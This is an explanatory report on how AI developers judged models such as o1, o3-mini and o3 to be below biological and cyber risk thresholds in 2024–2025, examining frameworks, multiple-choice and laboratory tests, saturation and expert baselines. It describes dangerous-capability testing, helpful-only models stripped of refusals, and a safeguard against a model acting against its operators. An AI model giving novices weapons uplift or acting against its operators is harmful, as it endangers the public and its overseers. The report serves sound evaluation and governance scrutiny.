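# How AI developers judged their models to be below biological and cyber risk thresholds, 2024–2025

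## What does it mean for a model to be below a risk threshold?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first one into effect in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own that December, and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, followed in May 2024. The three frameworks use different terms but have much the same design. Each sets risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company would have to add protections or stop. One example is the ability to walk a beginner through making a biological weapon. Before a major release, the company tests the model and makes a formal judgment, the verdict, on whether the model has reached a threshold. The verdict usually appears in the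 system card (or model card), the document published with a model to report its safety tests.

Through 2024 and into the spring of 2025, AI developers judged release after release to be below the biological and cyber risk thresholds, while scores on the tests behind those judgments rose.

When a developer judges a model to be below a risk threshold, it is mainly making a claim about what the model cannot do, even without safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that, until then, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release. A company can show that a model is able to do a task by having it do the task, but it has no equally direct way to show that a model is unable to. Much of the trouble with the published verdicts comes from this difficulty.

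### Why the companies wrote frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) follows an approach that METR, a nonprofit AI safety organization, introduced in 2023. Governments also encouraged this approach. The White House collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and in October the British government published a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, describes this as a series of rising risk levels, each with stricter measures. More commitments followed at international AI summits, and OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) cites the company's framework in reporting on those it made at Bletchley and Seoul.

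Strong safeguards cost money and get in the way of harmless users, so Anthropic wanted to keep the strictest ones for the most dangerous models. It took the idea of numbered levels from laboratory biosafety levels, as it explained in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. It also hoped other companies would copy the policy and regulators might learn from it.

All three companies allowed for their protections to depend on what other developers did. OpenAI and Anthropic could lower theirs if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as they acknowledged doing so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

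### The thresholds

OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on April 15, 2025. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was in force when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective March 31, 2025, kept the weapons threshold, named it CBRN-3, and added a higher threshold for helping state weapons programs. Google DeepMind replaced its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) with version 2.0 in February 2025.

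CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and a hardened target is a system that its owners have worked to defend.

| Framework | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 (High) | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out whole operations from a detailed strategy |
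| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | Gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| Anthropic, October 2024 (CBRN-3 from March 2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | No formal threshold, only "ongoing assessment" |
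| Google DeepMind, May 2024 (critical capability levels) | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, or an expert to develop novel ones | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organizations, or enables an amateur to carry out severe ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (critical capability levels) | Significantly assists an actor with few resources, substantially raising the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Drastically cuts the cost of whole attacks on weakly defended organizations, or cuts the cost of high-impact attacks tenfold or more |
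| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (alert thresholds) | A lower line on the company's tests, which flags that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing | The same |

OpenAI's first framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In the company's early verdicts, a model rated Medium could already be useful to specialists. In biology, Medium meant that the model meaningfully helped people who were already experts to create a known threat. High meant that it could give such help to someone with, say, an introductory undergraduate biology course. In cybersecurity, Medium meant that the model made skilled attackers more productive, and OpenAI's example was more than double the time saved.

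In contrast, Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in this period, so a Claude model could not be below one. Anthropic listed cyber operations among the abilities that might one day need stronger safeguards and promised to test for them before or after release, but it put off deciding where to set a threshold.

Most of the definitions are based on uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with other tools, but the companies chose different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker who had money, up to a year, and no specialized expertise at the start. Google DeepMind's baseline was no generative AI for CBRN weapons, but the AI tools of 2024 when measuring the savings on high-impact cyberattacks. Fixing the date matters because, if the comparison were always with the latest tools, each new model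 would have to beat its predecessor by a wide margin to count as dangerous. Capability could then increase greatly through a series of small steps without any developer recording that a model had crossed the threshold.

None of the biological thresholds contains a number. They use words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial", so the developer has to decide how much help is too much. Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would trigger stronger measures. OpenAI called its own levels speculative. One good reason for being vague is that a precise public list of worrying capabilities would interest people who want to cause harm. But the vagueness also means that an outsider with all the scores still could not work out whether the developer would judge a model to be below the threshold.

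Google DeepMind changed its wording again in September 2025. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the levels depend on "additional expected harm at severe scale", and a single cyber level replaces the earlier two. This shifts the judgment from what a model can do toward how much harm would probably result.

### Who decides, and what "reached" would have required

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a course of action. The chief executive or a designee decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in 2023 and kept it in the rewrite. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model rated High until safeguards had brought its score down to Medium, and it had to tighten security against theft. It would have had to stop developing a model rated Critical until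 safeguards brought the score down to High.

Anthropic's staff must argue in a Capability Report that the model is far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, decide whether the argument is sound. If they approve the release, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. A model below the threshold stays under ASL-2, the company's ordinary set of safeguards.

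A model at the weapons threshold needs ASL-3, which is much more demanding. Anthropic would have to build several layers of defense against misuse and show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get catastrophic help. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from state hackers who single out the company. Anthropic expected this to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. If the safeguards were not ready, it could use interim measures. If those proved inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, if the weakness was in security, delete the weights.

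Google DeepMind has an extra stage, which begins when a model crosses an alert threshold. The company assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level and draws up a response plan, which corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve. The plan may put release or further development on hold. If the model has reached the critical level, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level, and a governance body must find the case adequate before general release. For biology and cyber, the company also recommends security at the second level of a scale from the research organization RAND.

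Some new models do not need a new assessment. Anthropic runs its full assessment when a model appears notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. It defines "notably more capable" as a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic improvements) or six months of accumulated improvements. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI normally takes no additional safety measures for a model that it distills or fine-tunes from one already below High, unless it has reason to think the relevant ability has risen sharply.

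At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has reached the threshold are also responsible for the product, and deciding that it has means extra time and expense for them. Outside checks are limited. Anthropic commissions a yearly third-party review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers do not judge whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. By 2025, it was promising to work with outside evaluators where it judged that a release called for deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible".

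### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The most visible change was that OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels. It explained that they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", which is a slightly odd description of Medium, since the old release rule depended on it. The threshold that mattered had always been the one between Medium and High, and OpenAI kept it. But the rating no longer distinguishes a model that helps trained biologists from one that helps nobody, because both are now rated only as not High.

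OpenAI narrowed its definition of High for biology. Under the 2023 version, a model reached High if it could help a person with basic training create a threat or enable an expert to develop a new one. The revised version covers only helping novices create known threats, and it adds the comparison with 2021 tools. Help to experts now counts only at Critical, and only for a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

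The change to the hacking threshold is harder to classify as stricter or looser. The old text required a model to develop exploits against hardened targets, or to run whole operations from a detailed strategy. The new text covers "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which sounds like a lower bar, but the model must also remove a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale. Someone could judge the same test results to be High under the old text and below High under the new one, or the reverse.

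OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It now tracks a category only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet the criteria and planned to address it through usage policies and investigations of influence operations instead.

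The rewrite also changed what OpenAI does once a model reaches a threshold. The company assesses each safeguard separately instead of rerunning the danger tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now calls flawed. It may release a High model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. A model at High in cybersecurity needs protections even for large-scale use inside the company, in case the model itself acts against its operators.

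### The kinds of test

Multiple-choice questions, on topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, are the easiest to run because a computer can mark them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge they cover as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm, so low scores give an indirect signal of safety. Open-ended questions come closer to real use. The model writes a full answer, and assessors check whether it is accurate, adds anything to what is already on the web, and has enough detail for someone to act on.

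In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists work through a harmful scenario stage by stage and try to extract useful help from the model. Google DeepMind gives its experts a short summary of what the internet alone would provide at each stage, so they can judge how much the model adds. Expert probing catches things that a fixed list of questions misses, but its results depend on the experts' skill and patience.

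Trials with human participants measure uplift directly. In one of the sample tests that OpenAI sketched in 2023, a group of biologists would work on a written plan with a search engine, another group would use a search engine plus the model, and graders would compare the results. OpenAI proposed the same design for undergraduates. A good written plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out, however. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down, and only a trial in a physical laboratory can show whether a model makes up for the lack of it. Such trials are slow and expensive, but Google DeepMind concedes that tests of models alone are "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

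Hacking ability is easier to test automatically. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text, so it is clear whether it succeeded. Most challenges isolate one skill. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must chain many skills together, from first entry to data theft, without someone setting up each step. Even a range is usually simpler than a well-run company's network, which staff monitor for intruders.

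In 2025, OpenAI sorted its tests into two tiers because it had so many tests and releases. Every model the framework covers goes through automated "scalable evaluations", each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert probing or a laboratory study.

All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer scores zero, whatever it knows. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only version, trained not to refuse, and give it tools, careful prompts and repeated attempts. Anthropic commits to assuming that attackers may remove the safety training or steal the model. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, even after a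 serious effort at elicitation.

### How a test can rule out a danger

No company can test the real harm, so it tests something easier. Anthropic states the principle most clearly for a different risk, the automation of AI research. It considers it enough to show that a model cannot do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours, because a model that fails at those cannot replace a researcher. The reasoning behind such a rule-out test goes like this:

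1. Choose a task that anything capable of the real harm could certainly do.
2. Decide in advance what score would count as being able to do it, perhaps with the score of human specialists (the expert baseline) as a guide.
3. Give the model every reasonable chance to succeed.
4. If it still clearly fails, it lacks an ability that the harm requires, and the harm is ruled out for now.

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its model could coach a complete beginner through rebuilding a car engine. A real trial would take dozens of beginners, a garage and several months, so the company instead writes 100 multiple-choice questions about engine faults. Working mechanics average 70, and the company sets the pass mark at 60. Its first model scores 31, while guessing would score about 25. A model that cannot tell one fault from another will not get a beginner through a rebuild, so the company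 does not need to run the real trial.

The next model scores 78, which is higher than the mechanics scored. This does not show that the model can coach a beginner through a rebuild, because coaching also takes a feel for how tight a bolt should be and the ability to notice what the beginner has done wrong. But the company can no longer use the test as proof that the model cannot do it.

Some made-up probabilities show how much less informative the quiz has become. Suppose the company initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model could do the coaching. A model able to coach would have a 95 percent chance of passing the quiz, and a model unable to coach would have a 30 percent chance of passing on book knowledge alone. A fail would then lower the company's estimate from 20 percent to under 2 percent, and a pass would raise it to 44 percent. Now suppose that a year later every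 new model has absorbed the repair manuals, so even models unable to coach have a 90 percent chance of passing. A pass would then raise the estimate from 20 percent to only 21 percent. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

The company can now write a harder test or pay for the trial with beginners. It can also argue that beginners are held back mainly by lacking a feel for bolts, which no chatbot can teach. That may well be true, but it is an argument about mechanics, and the quiz results are not evidence for it.

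A failing score can also mislead. The model might have scored 75 with a service manual and five attempts at each question, in which case the 31 reflects the testers' limited effort rather than the model's ability. Or coaching might not require the skill the quiz tests, since a model can be bad at trivia but good at talking someone through a job. Inferring from a failing score that a model is below the threshold is only as sound as the claim that causing the real harm requires the tested skill. For weapons, that claim comes from expert judgment because nobody can check it by experiment.

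The frameworks differ on what a developer must do when its tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic must treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it, even when the model is not demonstrably close. If a model is "just barely below" the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may also limit further training until ASL-3 is in place. OpenAI has no such default. Once a model passes the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deep dive, and it decides by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind analyzes a model more closely when it crosses an alert threshold. By November 2025 it also had a formal status for models that it "cannot rule out" having reached a critical level, and it adds protections for those models. Given the same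 test results, one company could therefore have to add safeguards while another could release the model unchanged.

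## Why did OpenAI say o1 and o3-mini could not help novices make biological weapons?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It rated the model Medium for CBRN weapons. In a system card published a month earlier, it had rated GPT-4o, its main model at the time, Low. The new rating meant that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI judged that non-experts could not use the model to create one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. That judgment kept the model below High, the level that would have blocked its release.

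The only reason OpenAI gave was that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills, which the models "cannot replace". The September rating covered the whole o1 family, including the full o1 model that followed in December. When OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, on January 31, it also rated that model Medium and repeated the reason almost word for word, except that it now said the models "cannot yet replace" the skills.

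### How much rested on laboratory skills

OpenAI's 2023 framework already assumed that a Medium model might give an expert several kinds of help, including tacit knowledge, information about suppliers and plans for distribution. So OpenAI could not place a model below High just because some of the necessary knowledge is hard to find.

Even before o1-preview, getting written knowledge was no longer much of a barrier for novices. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about the main stages of creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a special version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Luca Righetti of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who published a detailed critique of the o1-preview tests in 2024, read the results off OpenAI's charts. Novices seemed to score 20–30 percent with the internet and 50–70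 percent with the model's help, while experts with the internet scored 30–50 percent. On these written questions, a model that OpenAI rated Low therefore seems to have helped novices match or outperform experts who had only the internet.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a result OpenAI reported a month later, when GPT-4o working alone scored about zero on what looked like the same kind of question. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking. If it did not, a model that scores about zero alone can still be very useful to a person who asks it follow-up questions, which is a reason for caution about every solo score below.

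According to OpenAI, the remaining obstacle for a novice was laboratory work. Few people dispute that making a biological weapon takes practical skill, but it is disputable whether a model can make up for a lack of it. Asking whether a model can "replace" that skill sets a rather high bar, since the threshold for High required only "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables someone with basic training to create a threat. A teacher can help a student by explaining why an experiment failed, without doing the laboratory work for them. OpenAI needed evidence that o1-preview could not coach novices in this way.

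### Three multiple-choice tests

In September 2024 that evidence was three multiple-choice tests. Righetti treated each as a rule-out test, asking whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice make a biological weapon and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it.

ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for biology. Each question gives an ordinary molecular biology protocol with an error added or a detail removed, and the test-taker has to choose the right fix. Righetti judged it harder than many textbook exams but still at the easy end of real laboratory work, particularly because it is multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence for OpenAI's verdict. But o1-preview did well. A near-final version scored 74.5 percent, against 57 percent for GPT-4o, and the finished model scored 81 percent. OpenAI did not say how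 people do on the test, although FutureHouse had published a score of about 79 percent for experts using Google.

Gryphon Scientific, a firm that advised on dangerous pathogens, worked with OpenAI on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI meant the answers to be obscure to anyone who had not tried the procedure or did not know the people who had. The test bears more directly on the premise about laboratory skills than ProtocolQA does, and a model's failure on it could have been decent evidence for that premise. The near-final o1-preview scored 69.1 percent and GPT-4o 66.7 percent. OpenAI described the difference as non-trivial, but 2.4 percentage points seems small.

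The larger problem was that OpenAI gave no expert score, so outsiders could not tell whether 69 percent was poor or excellent. Difficult multiple-choice tests often contain questions with wrong or disputed answers. Righetti pointed out that only 74 percent of the questions in GPQA, a popular set of graduate-level science problems, have uncontroversially correct answers, so 69 percent on OpenAI's test might already be what a good expert would get. The *GPT-4o System Card* had also reported 69 percent for GPT-4o on this test, taking the model's most common answer over ten attempts. The test therefore wasn't what moved the rating from Low to Medium.

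Cloning Scenarios, also from FutureHouse, is a set of questions about the outcomes of multi-step experiments in cutting and joining DNA, such as how long the finished strand should be. Human experts need specialized software and 10 to 60 minutes per question, and they get 60 percent right. Guessing would give 20 percent. The near-final o1-preview scored 39.4 percent, about halfway between guessing and the experts. FutureHouse thought its experts could have done better if they had tried harder.

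This was the only one of the three tests with a clear gap between o1-preview and the experts, but it was also the least suitable for ruling out risk. FutureHouse wrote it to find out whether AI could assist professional biologists with new research. Some CBRN threats involve no cloning, and the test has little to do with troubleshooting at the bench, so a model could fail it and still coach a novice well.

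The score is also questionable. Four of the five results OpenAI reported on this test were exactly 39.4 percent, and Righetti wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. The test's small size may partly explain the repeated score, because the public version has 33 questions and 13 right answers would give 39.4 percent. On a test of that length, the gap between o1-preview and the experts is seven questions.

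| Test, September 2024 | o1-preview | Experts | Easier than coaching a novice? | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81 percent (final model) | About 79 percent, with Google | Probably | No |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge | About 69 percent | Not given | Unclear, since the questions are secret | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4 percent | 60 percent | Probably not | Below experts, above guessing |

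Righetti also objected to how OpenAI had run the tests. Most of the scores came from a version of the model that was still in training. On the cloning questions, OpenAI did not give the model the DNA software that the human experts had. It also made no allowance for users finding better ways to work with the model after release. Anthropic had made such an allowance for Claude 3, which had not set off an alarm on any of the hard CBRN tests. It estimated a 30 percent chance that at least one test would set off an alarm within three months. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and did not know whether OpenAI could either. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail to make the criticism possible.

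### A government test of o1

Tests soon partly answered the objection about software. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, tested an early version of o1 before its release on December 5. The American institute tested the model on FutureHouse's questions and gave it a programming environment with packages for handling DNA sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

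With these tools, o1 still scored below the experts on Cloning Scenarios when it answered each question once. When the testers ran it 20 times per question and took its most frequent answer, it matched them. Repeated attempts, which cost far less than an expert's time, therefore closed the only clear gap from September. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to FutureHouse's collection of tests, reports that models have since passed the human score on these questions, though that score has its own caveats.

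The difference ran the other way on ProtocolQA, where the American institute found o1 weaker than the human experts, although OpenAI had put o1-preview slightly above them. The early version of o1 had trouble with tools and formatting. The institute also credited the human experts with a guess on each question they had declined to answer, which raised the human score. Differences like these are enough to change a result from "at expert level" to "below expert level" even when the model's knowledge is the same.

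The institute wrote that once a model reaches the experts' level, testers need other methods, such as studies of people working in a laboratory. Without such studies, it remained uncertain what o1's abilities meant for real-world risk.

### The missing laboratory study

OpenAI had one of these studies under way. In July 2024, two months before releasing o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) announced a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. Experts and novices would carry out harmless standard procedures with help from GPT-4o, which could process camera input and respond by voice. OpenAI said the study was needed because written tests do not fully measure hands-on lab skills.

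OpenAI's judgment of o1-preview depended on this difference between writing about laboratory work and doing it. But OpenAI released the model before the study was finished and shared no preliminary results. It described the multiple-choice tests as an early indicator of how the laboratory work might go. The o3-mini card contained no laboratory results either.

In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The data, published in December, were more modest. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, described a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The three-day task was to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin.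 Five participants had only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT with o1, and the researchers encouraged them to use its deep research mode, which searches the web and writes up what it finds.

Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. In groups this small, one person's performance can change the result, and the researchers said the study could not reach statistical significance. They also helped participants who got stuck. They described the results as consistent with uplift in practical skills and recommended larger studies.

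Most of the internet-only group eventually completed the procedure with some human help, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to show how much the AI added. Beginners did better at lab work than OpenAI's premise might suggest, at least on a simple and safe procedure. Participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down, and in earlier trials a voice-and-video version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Even if OpenAI had held back o1-preview until this study was done, it still would not have known whether the model had reached High.

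### The tests behind the o3-mini verdict

By January 2025, OpenAI was reporting a much broader set of biological tests, several of which now had expert baselines. The tests ranged from written planning to troubleshooting and operating laboratory software. Where the table below gives one score for o3-mini without comment, OpenAI either reported only one score or reported no important difference between versions of the model.

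| Test | What the model does | o3-mini | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Writes full answers about five stages of creating a threat | On four stages, over 20 percent or twice GPT-4o's pass rate | None reported |
| Expert comparisons | Writes answers that biologists compare with an expert's | Beat the expert answers on all three criteria | Top-scoring experts with the internet |
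| Expert probing | Helps seven biologists answer long-form questions | All seven found it significantly useful | No control group |
| Virology troubleshooting | Picks answers to 350 questions about failed experiments | 53 percent (o1: 59 percent) | Above the average human score |
| BioLP-Bench | Gives short answers on 11 laboratory protocols | At the expert level | 38.4 percent |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Writes a fix for each of 108 faulty protocols | 18 percent helpful-only, 23 percent as released | Median 42 percent, consensus 54 percent |
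| Tacit knowledge | Picks answers to obscure practical questions | 68 percent helpful-only | 80th percentile 63 percent, consensus 80 percent |
| Tacit knowledge, open-ended | Suggests remedies for 50 problems from experts' careers | Similar to o1 | None reported |
| Laboratory software | Does computer chores such as ordering DNA | 92 percent on two tasks, zero on a third (helpful-only, with a browser) | None reported |
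| Novel threat design | Helps experts devise new threats | No result reported | None reported |

The long-form questions were the oldest part of the suite, and Gryphon helped write them and their marking scheme. OpenAI used a version of o1-preview without refusals to mark the answers, after checking its judgment against a biosecurity expert's. The released o3-mini reliably refused these questions, so the scores come from the helpful-only version. OpenAI said the test was "reaching a point of saturation" because models could already bring together risky biological information quite well.

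In the expert comparisons, 46 biologists made thousands of choices between an expert's answer and one from a model answering without safety refusals. OpenAI drew each expert answer from the three best that experts with internet access had written. The biologists judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The helpful-only o3-mini beat both o1 and the experts on all three criteria.

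Ease of execution was the closest the written tests came to measuring whether a model could help novices. If specialists find a model's instructions more accurate and easier to carry out than a good expert's, a beginner who has those instructions does not lack written guidance. But nobody tried to follow them, and a procedure can look easy on paper because it leaves out the step where beginners go wrong.

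The seven biologists in the probing exercise spent a week with the helpful-only model. Four said it sped up their searches and gave them information they would not have found online, while one valued it mainly as a starting point. The biologists also caught it making up details. These results reasonably support the Medium rating, which is about helping experts, but they provide almost no information about novices. An expert can spot an invented detail that a beginner would act on. But a beginner has more to learn, and OpenAI acknowledged that people who used a model for weeks or months might benefit more than its tests could show.

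Two items in the suite concerned other parts of the framework. The software tasks are mainly relevant to the Critical level, which a model could reach by using connected equipment to carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet fully automate such work. The questions about novel designs concerned the other route to the High level, which is enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI listed this evaluation but gave no result, and its summary of the verdict covered only the risk from experts reproducing known threats and the risk from non-experts.

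OpenAI assessed radiological and nuclear risk more directly. It trained ten specialists on the definitions of its four risk levels and had them rate their own conversations with the helpful-only o3-mini. They rated 61 of the 123 conversations Low, 54 Medium and 8 High, and further expert reviews lowered all eight High ratings. People can disagree about how much weight those downgrades deserve, but the specialists were at least judging risk by the framework's own definitions. OpenAI published no such ratings for help to novices in biology.

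### Typical experts and pooled experts

OpenAI reported two kinds of baseline for the tacit-knowledge test. o3-mini did better than most experts by one baseline and worse than "the experts" by the other.

The 80th-percentile expert scored 63 percent on this test, so the helpful-only o3-mini, at 68 percent, outscored more than four-fifths of the PhD scientists. The experts' consensus score, found by marking the answer they agreed on for each question, was 80 percent. Pooling helps because people tend to make different mistakes, which get outvoted. If 19 people each had a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 81 percent of the time.

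OpenAI's verdict looks better when the models are compared with the specialists' consensus answers. That standard has some merit, because a pooled score roughly indicates the highest score anyone could get on a test with some bad questions. Making a weapon also requires getting a long series of steps right, and someone with the average specialist's error rate might fail.

The threshold, however, concerns whether a novice gets meaningful help. A novice with no scientist to ask would gain a great deal from one good scientist, and even more from one with more obscure laboratory knowledge than four-fifths of the field. Individual experts are therefore a better comparison than a consensus of experts, and a model that beats most of them has not clearly fallen short of the threshold. If experts' answers are pooled, the model's should be too. The American institute ran o1 20 times per question, which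 did roughly what consensus does for people and was enough to bring o1 up to the expert score on Cloning Scenarios.

The new baselines also settled a question that Righetti had left open, by showing that o1-preview, at about 69 percent, had already been above the 80th percentile in September 2024. So had GPT-4o, which was rated Low. The gap to the consensus score persisted. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that none of the models it tested had passed 80 percent. Since scores barely moved while models improved at nearly everything else, the test may measure how many obscure facts a model has picked up rather than whether it can coach a novice.

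### Which results still supported the verdict

The best evidence for OpenAI's conclusion was the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI removed the answer options from FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions and had 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience answer them. The released o3-mini scored 23 percent, about the same as o1 and o1-preview. The median scientist scored 42 percent and the consensus 54 percent, so the models fell short of the scientists on either baseline.

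On the multiple-choice version of the test, o1-preview had scored 81 percent, level with experts. Without the answer options, it scored roughly a quarter of that, while human scores fell by about half (with different people answering). Much of what had looked like troubleshooting skill in September seems to have been skill at recognizing the right answer. Because a novice with a failed experiment has no list of answers to choose from, the version without options gave better evidence, and its results supported OpenAI's conclusion.

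This is only one test, though, and it is less conclusive than the gap suggests. The median scientist got more than half of the questions wrong but could presumably still teach a beginner a good deal, so a low score does not rule out useful coaching. A model that scores half as well as a scientist may still help a novice a lot. The helpful-only version also scored lower than the released one, 18 percent against 23, although removing refusals should, if anything, raise the score. The difference is about five questions, so it may be due to chance, or OpenAI may not have got the best performance out of the helpful-only model.

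On BioLP-Bench, by contrast, o3-mini reached the expert level of 38.4 percent. This test also asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, with short written answers instead of multiple choice. The baselines may explain some of the conflict. Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-Bench, used graduate students as his experts because he could not afford senior ones. He has also noted that models' results on the two tests match poorly. GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53 and 48 percent on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, but 17 and 7 percent on BioLP-Bench. OpenAI considered its version of ProtocolQA more diverse and better verified, which is a fair reason to give it more weight, but not to ignore o3-mini's expert-level score on a test of much the same skill.

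By January 2025, the other results had also stopped supporting the verdict. On virology troubleshooting, every model OpenAI plotted beat the average human score, and o1 was 18 points above GPT-4o. The long-form questions were close to saturation, and biologists preferred o3-mini's answers to those of strong experts. OpenAI's claim about laboratory skills therefore rested on one open-ended test, a lower score than pooled experts on another, and a general belief that bench work is hard to learn from text. These results do not show that o3-mini could have taken a novice through making a weapon.

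That belief may well have been correct in January 2025, but OpenAI did not rely on it for long. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, published the following month, omits the sentence about laboratory skills from its biological verdict and describes the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

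## How could deep research and o3 be on the cusp and still below the biological threshold?

Deep research, the ChatGPT mode that searches the web and writes up what it finds, ran on an early, browsing-tuned version of o3, the reasoning model that followed o1. In the system card, dated February 25, 2025, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological threats, the same rating as o3-mini. It also warned that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would put a model at High. On April 16, OpenAI (2025) released the finished o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. It repeated the warning almost word for word and again judged that the models had not reached High.

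A model can be close to a threshold without having reached it, so OpenAI could consistently describe these models as both on the cusp and below the threshold. But showing that a model is slightly below a threshold takes better evidence than showing that it is far below, and from January to April OpenAI published fewer biological tests with each of these releases.

### How the explanation disappeared

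OpenAI opened the biological part of each system card with a short summary. The main points of the three summaries were as follows:

| | o3-mini, January | Deep research, February | o3 and o4-mini, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Can help them plan how to reproduce a known threat | Same | Same |
| Novices | Does not enable them to create threats | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping them | Same as February |
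| Reason for staying below High | Making a threat takes laboratory skills that models cannot yet replace | None | None |
| Forecast | Help to experts may be an early sign of later abilities | Models will cross the High threshold "in the near future" | Both earlier forecasts |
| Verdict | Medium | Medium | Below High |

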